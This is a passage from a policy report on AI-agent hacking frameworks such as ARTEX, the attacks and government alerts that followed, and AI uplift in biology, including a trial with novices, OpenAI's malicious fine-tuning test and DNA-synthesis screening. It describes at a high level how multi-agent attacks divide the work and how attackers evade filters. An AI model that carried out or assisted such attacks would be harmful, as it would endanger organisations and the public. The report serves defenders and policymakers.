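| Three South Korean banks | A Chinese-speaking hacker | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
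| More than 90 organisations | A South Korean gang; police arrested seven suspects | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, according to Microsoft | At least 162 customer environments compromised |
| More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike | At least nine organisations compromised |
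| Financial institutions, mainly in Southeast Asia | Storm-3358, a criminal group thought to operate in Cambodia, according to Microsoft | No figures published |

Press reports differ on the ConnectWise attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes it as giving access to more than 2,250 customer environments. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* and an FBI post quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) describe attempted sign-ins. The second description fits the evidence better, because the security company Huntress confirmed only 162 compromises, about 7 per cent of the total.

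Microsoft later named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, including the two Storm groups above. The best known is Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their arsenal* (2026). Attackers have also used other frameworks, such as CyberStrikeAI. The security company TrendAI analysed its use against Japanese targets, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

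The evidence is weaker for some of the most prominent victims. The European Commission had to shut down its personnel system and a medical reimbursement system after an attack that reportedly involved ARTEX. Three American intelligence bodies, including the CIA, lost data to unidentified attackers who "apparently used" it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX*. Nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible.

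#### Which models the attackers used

Check Point, a security company, found ten ARTEX servers whose operators had accidentally left their databases open. Chinese models dominated on these servers, with DeepSeek's Flash family the most common, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Operators had set up American models on three of the ten. The sample is small and includes only careless operators, so more skilled groups may use other models.

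It is also unclear how many of these attackers ran downloaded weights, since ARTEX can use a model that somebody else hosts. The NCSC blamed free frameworks combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resellers of model access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attackers steal access instead. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes an ARTEX campaign, observed by Amazon, that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

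The attacks are therefore good evidence that AI agents help intruders, but weaker evidence that intruders depend on published weights. If most attackers rent access to models, hosting companies could stop many of them, at least until they switch to running copies on their own machines.

#### How much the frameworks helped

Italy's national cybersecurity agency found that AI hacking frameworks gave less experienced attackers a power and reach they had rarely achieved with traditional hacking, according to Otto (2026) in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world*. But Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were still working out how to run the frameworks, and that some people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors. He expects a larger change if someone starts selling the whole setup as a service.

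Check Point's findings similarly suggest that agents can do much of an intruder's work but cannot yet reliably make money from it. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 objectives, and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further instructions. They found serious vulnerabilities, but the attacker earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft.

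### The alerts

Microsoft's report on Storm-3358, published on 6 November, recommended that organisations watch for unusual scanning, set up decoys to distract automated tools and use AI in their own defence. Over the next three and a half weeks, government agencies published alerts with broadly similar advice.

| Alert | What prompted it | Models named | Technical indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | Attacks since at least August | Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok, Kimi | Yes |
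| Switzerland, 24 November | First confirmed attacks in the country | None reported | None reported |
| Britain, 24 November | A rise in attacks since September | None; open models in general | None reported |
| Germany, 26 November | Attackers' recent behaviour | None reported | None reported |
| Italy, late November | Observed attacks | None reported; it named DeepSeek's agent software | None reported |
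| Canada, November | Growing use of automated tools, and intrusions into government networks | None reported | None reported |
| CISA, 30 November | "Numerous incidents" in the United States | None | None |

#### The FBI

The FBI's notice gave the most technical detail. According to NDTV Profit, the FBI told organisations to list every application they expose to the internet, restrict cloud administration to trusted networks, limit each application's permissions, and search for passwords and keys that staff had left exposed. The notice also contained indicators of compromise, according to iAfrica. The FBI marked it for unrestricted sharing, so even a small company with no government contacts could use it.

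The notice also said that ARTEX works best on systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and tools for sales staff, so IT managers can act now to protect them.

The FBI also named models, of which DeepSeek's Flash family was the most common. Naming them did not require the kind of legal power Germany has, and it probably made little difference to network operators. An attacker can connect the same framework to a different model, so a utility needs the same defenses whichever model the attacker uses. The names are more useful to the companies that develop and host the models, which can look for misuse among their customers, and to government testers deciding what to test next.

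#### Switzerland and Britain

The Swiss Federal Office for Cybersecurity (BACS) published its alert within days of receiving the first reports. These came from companies and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors, according to BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*. Since April 2025, Swiss law has required infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks within 24 hours, which may explain why BACS acted so quickly. CISA's equivalent rule was still under review in November.

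BACS told companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours and to require a second login step for everything that staff can reach from outside. It also advised them to restrict access by country or address, limit user permissions, watch for unusual behaviour and test their defences regularly, according to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*. In the alert, BACS mentioned ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI and reported that the number of such tools had nearly doubled since October.

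Every AI-assisted attack known to BACS succeeded, but companies are far more likely to notice and report an attack that worked, so Inside IT's headline about a 100 per cent success rate is misleading. Vapor Panda's campaign is a better guide to how often such attacks work. CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of more than 200 targets, or under 5 per cent, though it may have missed some.

The NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on the same day as the Swiss alert. It named ARTEX and five other frameworks, and warned that "different tools come and go", as Martin quotes it. Its eight-point plan was more specific than most. Besides the usual advice on exposed systems and logins, it recommended limiting how many requests an account can make, using tests that tell people from automated programs, and planting honeytokens, which are fake files or passwords that no legitimate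 user would touch. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the whole plan.

#### Germany, Italy and Canada

The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, warned on 26 November of a possible "avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks became available at bargain prices. Her warning was about a type of attack, so the BSI did not need to tell people to stop using a particular product, as it had done with Kaspersky.

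Italy's agency gave the clearest public account of how the agents divide the work. In the attacks it observed, one agent coordinated five others, which gathered information, mapped the target, looked for vulnerabilities, broke in and maintained access. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours. After breaking into one machine, they used it to reach others that were not directly connected to the internet, according to Otto. Directive 26-04 does little to stop such movement inside a network.

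On 30 November, Canada's government announced that it might take some public websites and services offline while it installed updates, and it confirmed intrusions into government networks, according to KIberblick's *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* (2026). The country's cyber agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, published an advisory on attackers' growing use of automated and AI tools and contributed to CISA's alert.

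#### CISA

CISA's alert named five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The incidents that prompted it affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk notes that CISA did not disclose the number of incidents or which federal agencies they affected. The alert did not identify any attackers.

The advice covered exposed systems, updates, logins, permissions and barriers within networks. CISA also recommended storing logs on a separate system that an intruder can't alter, practising how to preserve evidence, and deciding in advance who may disconnect a system during an attack. Deciding this in advance costs little money and is especially useful against fast attacks. If an intruder needs less than three hours to take control, an employee who spends two hours seeking a manager's permission loses most of the time available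 to respond.

The lack of indicators is a limited problem because CISA linked to the FBI notice, which had some. A list of known addresses also soon goes out of date. Microsoft has found that attackers using ARTEX can change details such as their internet address to avoid simple filters, according to Help Net Security.

Attackers find it harder to disguise how the frameworks behave. In one case Storm-0940 tried common passwords on many Microsoft 365 accounts and produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. A company can notice that without a list of addresses, as long as somebody or something checks the logs.

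### Attacks came before the alerts

All the November alerts responded to attacks that had already happened, and their publishers generally said so. None of the public accounts mentions a capability test as the trigger.

National agencies do sometimes warn about capabilities before anyone uses them. Examples include the Five Eyes statement and the NCSC's December post about GPT-6.2 Astra, which relied directly on UK AISI's tests. In its annual review, shortly before its November alert, the NCSC also forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). These early warnings contained much less detail than the alerts that followed attacks.

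The length of the delay depends heavily on what counts as the first warning. CyberScoop updated its story on the Five Eyes statement on 23 June, so the intervals in the second column are minimums. Microsoft first warned about Storm-0940's use of ARTEX on 21 October.

| Alert | Days after the Five Eyes statement | Days after ARTEX's release (26 July) | Days after Microsoft's first warning (21 October) |
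|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | At least 143 | 110 | 23 |
| Switzerland and Britain, 24 November | At least 154 | 121 | 34 |
| Germany, 26 November | At least 156 | 123 | 36 |
| CISA, 30 November | At least 160 | 127 | 40 |

If the count starts from Microsoft's report of 6 November instead, the FBI took 7 days and CISA took 24. CISA emailed subscribers on 1 December, a day after the date on the alert.

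The agencies could not have described ARTEX in June, when the Five Eyes statement came out, because it didn't exist publicly, so the five months since then are not a fair measure of their speed. The 40 days between Microsoft's warning and CISA's alert are harder to excuse, since Microsoft had already connected the tool to attacks on hundreds of organisations. CrowdStrike had linked it to the South Korean bank attacks even earlier, at the beginning of October. Vapor Panda began its campaign on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations within eleven days, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). An alert in late October might have helped some of the later victims.

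CISA may have had good reasons to wait. It was responding to incidents with a reduced workforce, and the FBI notice had already reached many of the same readers. It might also have needed time to confirm that the incidents were related. Outsiders don't know when CISA saw its first case, so they can't tell how much of the delay was avoidable.

#### What a capability test could have added

Existing tests might not have predicted these attacks well. UK AISI measures how far a model gets into one simulated network, while the attackers gained a lot from trying many networks at once. If an attack succeeds against a fraction *p* of *N* targets, the attacker can expect *Np* break-ins. At 4.5 per cent, roughly Vapor Panda's confirmed rate, an attacker can expect to break into about one organisation out of 22, or nine out of 200. A model that fails on most targets can still do serious damage if each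 attempt takes few resources.

The government evaluations of DeepSeek described earlier covered V4 Pro, but attackers on the exposed servers preferred the cheaper Flash models. Testing only the strongest open-weight model gives an upper limit on what attackers can do with open weights, but doesn't show which model is good enough for ordinary crime.

A different test could have given defenders useful advice earlier. ARTEX was public from 26 July, as were many of the models it works with, so testers could have run them together on a cyber range in August and recorded the activity in the logs. Their report could have described the bursts of requests and recommended honeytokens more than two months before the November alerts. It would not have shown which forgotten systems were most at risk in practice, because only attacks on real victims could show that.

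### Whether the usual advice still worked

The agencies largely repeated advice they had given for years because, according to CISA, the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft and the NCSC reached the same conclusion, and the NCSC added that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

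The evidence supports this, but "known weaknesses" covers several problems with different solutions. In the NCSC's cases, attackers mostly used default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak APIs (the interfaces programs use to exchange data). These are familiar kinds of mistake, but a company could meet every deadline in Directive 26-04 and still lose its data through a key that a programmer had left in public code. Microsoft described an AI agent that took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for such secrets to taking data from a protected cloud store.

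Updates still matter, because BACS found that agents also exploited known software flaws. Google, quoted by The Blaze, has warned that attackers use AI to study each new patch, work out what it fixes and attack organisations that haven't installed it. Faster patching shortens the time during which such attacks can work. The Swiss limit of 24 hours leaves attackers less time than CISA's three days, though few organisations are likely to meet it.

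Patching is usually too slow once an attack has started. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours, so defenders have to rely on measures already in place. For example, a second login step stops most password guessing no matter how many passwords an agent tries, and it works even when no one is on duty.

The advice on detection is more likely to go out of date, because it depends on the frameworks being noisy. They currently "trade stealth for speed", in the NCSC's words, and touch almost everything they find, including honeytokens. The NCSC warns that developers may design future frameworks to be quieter. Defenders who rely on bursts of activity would then miss intrusions that they can catch now. Capability tests could help with this in particular, because testers could run a new framework on a monitored range and learn, before victims do, whether the usual signs still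 appear.

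## Warnings about biological uplift

Organisations could follow the advice in the November alerts because they knew how to fix the weaknesses it covered. Recipients of a warning that a model helps people make a biological weapon have no comparable fix. A new vaccine takes months even when everything goes well, so defenders have to concentrate on other things an attacker needs, such as genetic material, equipment and time to work unnoticed.

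Suppose CAISI confirmed the finding in the earlier example, that extra training lets a published model guide novices through work on a dangerous pathogen. A hospital's IT manager could not act on that finding, but DNA-synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, could check orders and customers more closely. Laboratories could monitor their stocks more closely, police could investigate unusual purchases, and health authorities could look for the pathogen in patients and prepare treatments.

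Sharing a warning with many recipients is riskier in biology than in cybersecurity. A detailed report on a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix, but one on how a model helped novices complete a hard laboratory step could stay useful to attackers for many years.

### Who would act, and on what authority

The United States has no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The program requires laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins to register with the health or agriculture department and accept inspections. A novice who keeps a listed pathogen in an unregistered garage laboratory breaks the law, but inspectors don't know the laboratory exists.

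The FBI can act before anyone falls ill, because developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime. But it needs a suspect or a suspicious purchase to start from, and a capability warning provides neither. The Department of Health and Human Services has the doctors and vaccine programmes. O'Brien and colleagues wanted it to lead the response to such warnings, but none of the American reporting rules for AI assigns it that role.

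CISA would have little to do in response to a warning about biological uplift. Two pairs of bills from September 2026 would give it and its parent department more responsibility for biotechnology, according to The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The bills concern protecting genetic data and biotechnology facilities from malicious actors, which is useful if hackers break into a laboratory's computers, but they would not make CISA responsible for a pathogen.

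Britain divides the work more explicitly. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, assigns each of its 15 goals to one or more departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which contains UK AISI, leads on responsible innovation, including DNA screening. A counter-proliferation centre leads on stopping people from making biological weapons, and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) leads on surveillance. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 also gives the Home Office and police binding powers over the security of laboratories that hold listed pathogens.

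| Task after a warning | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | CAISI, with other agencies; voluntary agreements | UK AISI; voluntary agreements |
| Set rules for DNA orders | White House and NIST, through conditions on research funding | DSIT, through voluntary guidance |
| Investigate suspects | FBI, under criminal law | Police, under criminal law |
| Secure listed pathogens | Federal Select Agent Program, by law | Home Office and police, by law |
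| Detect outbreaks and prepare treatments | Department of Health and Human Services | UKHSA and the Department of Health and Social Care |

Health authorities could use a warning without publishing it. UKHSA tests wastewater at 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens, and could consider adding the one in the warning. Eighteen NHS sites are setting up a service that identifies respiratory infections from genetic material in a patient's sample. Identification has taken seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. Faster diagnosis helps against natural outbreaks too, so it would be worth having even if the warning were wrong.

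In October the British government announced a new body for this kind of defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out funding of up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government money. The rest is mostly computing and model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will be an independent non-profit, starting with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It could help after a warning, but its initial work does not include testing models for danger. It would also have a conflict of interest in judging OpenAI's or Anthropic's models while it relied on those companies for much of its support.

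### What the two institutes test

Testers can measure a model's ability in biology in several ways, which differ greatly in cost. They can give the model exam questions about virology or laboratory practice, have experts mark plans that people write with and without the model, or observe what novices can do in a laboratory. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and only a laboratory test shows whether they can carry out a plan.

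According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the US AI Action Plan has CAISI lead evaluations alongside agencies with expertise in biological risks. These agencies work with CAISI through TRAINS, the testing group that includes the National Institutes of Health. Outsiders know little about the tests. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that when the government announced the 2026 agreements with developers, it did not disclose what controls, if any, it expected to impose on models because of the test results. CAISI's most detailed recent reports cover hacking and general ability, so they would not help a DNA company judge a biological warning.

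*Britain's Biological Security Strategy*, from King's College London, lists among the country's recent achievements "a standing capacity" to test whether leading AI could assist chemical or biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute also publishes some of its findings. The government lists the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) among its publications on AI and biology, and says a second edition will further assess leading models' biological capabilities.

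An annual report is a good way to inform ministers about a trend, but it is slow to produce a warning about a particular model. The institute's July 2026 study did name models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it covered only hacking. A health official who wanted to know what those models could do in biology would have to ask the institute directly.

Private groups do some of this testing too. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, says that evaluators' access varies from one developer to another and that companies often define the scope of the tests themselves. SecureBio wants the federal government to secure meaningful access for independent evaluators. Evaluators already have this access to models with public weights, but they still need biologists, computers and a safe way to handle what they find.

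### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on uplift. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, running without safety classifiers.

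The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered in advance the main outcome they would measure.

The trial measured whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore found no sign that chatbots helped novices finish the tasks.

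Nine successes are too few to tell whether the chatbots helped. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

The tasks turned out to be much harder than anyone had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. They calculated afterwards that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. A larger trial could settle the question, but it would have to be a good deal larger. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a conventional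 two-sided test, gives the number of people needed in each group as roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would require about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part.

#### Signs of a smaller benefit

The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with chatbots and 55.3 per cent without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The chatbot group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

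Combining all five tasks in one statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would complete a task unaided, about 28 per cent would do so with a chatbot, and plausibly anywhere from 15 to 52 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

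The study also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate. This may be the study's most important finding for someone assessing a threat, because the number of people who eventually succeed depends partly on how many start and keep going, and chatbots seem to have helped with both.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and the chatbot users' belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Perhaps novices couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, or hadn't learned to ask for what they needed. If the problem was how they asked, people with more practice could get more out of the same models.

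The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so its results apply only to particular laboratory skills. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. They had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind judging left little room to influence the result.

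### OpenAI's test of its own open weights

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff tried to find out how dangerous a determined person could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them with access to the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles.

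The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields. High is the level at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The researchers judged that gpt-oss might "marginally increase" biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models, without substantially advancing what was available. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already matched or came close to the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests.

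This study is the right kind of test for the earlier example, in which the danger appears only after extra training. OpenAI's training methods are among the best in the industry, so most attackers would probably have done worse. The results are also fairly consistent with the laboratory trial, in which some of the novices had access to o3 and the group as a whole showed no clear gain in finishing the core tasks. A weaker model would be unlikely to help them more, unless its special training made it better at exactly what they found difficult.

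The conclusion calls for caution because OpenAI tested its own product shortly before launching it, and used computer tests rather than trials with novices in a laboratory. Comparing a model with those already public can also hide a gradual increase. If each of six releases improves slightly on the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution marginal while the total becomes large.

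### What developers have said since

Developers have become more worried. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of DNA-synthesis companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Senator Jon Ossoff quoted this passage to the president's science adviser three weeks later (Ossoff, 2026).

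The letter is a forecast by well-informed people with commercial interests. Its signatories ask for legal duties on companies that make DNA and not on companies that make AI models, as the Congressional Research Service observes. But DNA companies also signed it, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the risk was imaginary.

Better evidence exists, but much of it is private. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* notes that Anthropic let SecureBio read an unredacted version of the chemical and biological section of its February 2026 risk report, and that SecureBio published a review. SecureBio called the review the first of its kind. Outside reviewers with this kind of access can check a company's reasoning without making the details public.

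Other evidence also suggests a growing risk but measures something different. The New York Times reported in April that chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. This shows that chatbots will give such instructions, but not whether a novice could use them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that agents may increasingly run several specialised biology programs in sequence, from planning an experiment to controlling automated equipment. If so, a person's poor laboratory skills would matter less.

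Not everyone expects rapid change. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Nobel laureate chemist Jennifer Doudna, who said in June that "biology is complex" and that she did not see chatbots producing brand-new ideas. Her point applies mainly to inventing new pathogens, since a novice copying a known one needs a great deal of practical help rather than a new idea.

### How a null result and a warning can both be right

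A recipient of a developer's warning in December 2026 might look up the laboratory trial and wrongly conclude that the developer was exaggerating. The warning and the trial could both be sound, because they are about different questions.

The trial measured average performance with models from mid-2025. Participants got GPT-5 only in August, on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. A warning about a model released in late 2026 concerns a model the participants never used. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, or the effect of models combined with other tools.

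Actual users may also differ from the trial's participants, who were novices given four hours of training in using chatbots. A biology graduate might gain more from the same model because they know which answers to distrust, or less because they have less to learn. A developer testing a model it has retrained for one purpose is doing something closer to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning than to testing an ordinary chatbot.

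A warning could be justified even for 2025 models, because the trial can't exclude a doubling of the success rate. But the trial makes very large claims about those models hard to believe. If a developer claimed that a chatbot from that period made novices ten times as likely to succeed at an ordinary laboratory task, the recipient should want excellent evidence.

Recipients will rarely have time to repeat such a trial. Nearly eight months passed between its first session and the publication of the paper, which is longer than UK AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. If biology moves at a similar pace, a government that waited for a full trial would get the results after people could already download a more capable model. CAISI or UK AISI would probably test the retrained model on written tasks, ask biologists to judge whether its advice was sound, and perhaps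 run a small laboratory study on the step that worried the developer most. Such evidence is enough to justify cheap precautions, such as closer checks on DNA orders.

### Screening DNA orders

A DNA-synthesis company makes DNA from genetic sequences that customers submit, then ships it to them. Companies that screen orders do two checks before making anything. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and staff review any match. The company also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. If doubts remain, it can refuse the order and report it.

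Screening matters because synthesis lets people obtain dangerous genetic material without a natural sample, as the US health department explained in its 2023 guidance (Federal Register, 2023). Screening can't stop someone who has a natural sample, and it can't easily catch an entirely new design. NIST has warned that current tools might miss DNA sequences of concern designed with AI.

#### The American rules

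American guidance on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as voluntary best practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the Biden administration made following it a condition of federal funding, and how President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 then left its future uncertain. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework.

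The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The fullest account of it is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

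The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. These machines must not run a job unless a verified screening program has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

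These incentives are strong for a university but do not affect a criminal buying with private money, because NSTM-6 does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may decide to screen everybody, but a supplier that sells only to private customers can avoid the expense. The policy will not be fully in force until October 2027.

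It does, however, give NIST a way to act on a biological warning. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. If CAISI's testers confirmed that a public model helps novices with a particular pathogen, colleagues elsewhere in NIST could check whether screening programs catch the relevant orders, and change the list if they don't. Suppliers would have to follow the updated standard without learning which model had prompted the change.

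Changing the list would help less if the model mainly teaches laboratory skills. A pathogen that worries experts is probably on the list already, but more kinds of people might now succeed with it. Checking customers more carefully would be a better response. A supplier could no longer treat an order from an unknown person with no laboratory as low-risk on the assumption that they couldn't use the DNA.

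NIST can tighten the technical standards, though the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". The White House could extend the requirement through government purchasing, as Hopkins (2026) recommends in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Only Congress can clearly bind suppliers that have no connection with federal money.

Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Hopkins thinks an American requirement could spread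 abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet it.

#### The British rules

Britain's rules are weaker. The government's 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary. The July progress report promised a decision within a year on whether to put the guidance on a statutory footing. It also promised to examine options for legislation to reduce risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities". Officials had also surveyed the industry to find out how many suppliers and customers followed the guidance.

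In August, unnamed people told reporters that ministers were considering changing existing law to make screening compulsory, along with a duty to report worrying orders to the authorities. The government said only that it was weighing "what more may be needed". Keir Starmer's government, which made the July commitments, has since left office, so its successor may not keep to its timetable.

Until Parliament acts, DSIT could respond to a confirmed warning by revising the guidance or phoning the suppliers it knows. Responsible companies would probably cooperate, but security officials worry most about the companies that wouldn't, and customers can also order from suppliers overseas. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records a minister's answer that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had been asked to present its cost-benefit analysis of British screening to officials.

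### Publishing or restricting a finding

One reason to publish warnings is that the DNA suppliers, laboratories and hospitals that need them are scattered across many countries, and no government has a complete list. Publication also lets other scientists find mistakes, which matters when companies set the terms of their own tests. Politicians, who are being asked to impose costs on an industry, will find it easier to vote for compulsory screening if they can read the evidence, including contrary evidence such as the laboratory trial's main result.

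If governments publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, outsiders will learn to treat silence as a warning, but they won't know what the danger is.

The case for restricting these reports is that attackers might read them. A report that names the model, the extra training and the laboratory step that became easier would save an attacker months of trial and error, and if the model's weights are open, the developer could not block that use beforehand. Even a report of failure can help an attacker if it shows where novices get stuck.

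Defenders can also reveal their own weaknesses. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" as one of four aims for DNA security by 2030, meaning that a bad actor should not be able to work out easily which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The other aims are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, that 90 per cent catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily.

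NSTM-6 makes it harder to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen. Federally funded researchers must be able to find out which suppliers have certification, so an attacker can probably find out which ones lack it. Some uncertainty remains, because a supplier without certification may still screen well. The surest remedy is to require every supplier to screen, which would leave no non-screening suppliers to find. NIST should also notify suppliers privately of failed tests and publish only overall results.

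Most of the disagreement about publication is about details that few recipients need. A government could publish the size of the effect and send the details to the people who can use them.

| Recipient | Needs to know | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's screening staff | Which pathogen the orders might relate to | How the developer retrained the model |
| DNA-synthesis companies | What to screen for and which customers to check more closely | The model's name and test results |
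| FBI or British police | What kinds of purchase deserve a second look | The laboratory procedure |
| Health authorities | Which pathogen to look for and treat | The model's name and the extra training |
| Legislators and the public | How much the model helped, and how sure the testers are | The pathogen, the procedure and the extra training |

The developer and the testers are each poorly placed to decide alone which facts belong in which row, because the developer has a product to protect and AI testers may not recognise a biologically sensitive detail. Hong and colleagues gave that decision to an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who considered the risks of publication before authorising it. CAISI and UK AISI could each appoint a similar board now, with members who already hold security clearances, so that a warning isn't delayed while officials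 look for a virologist.
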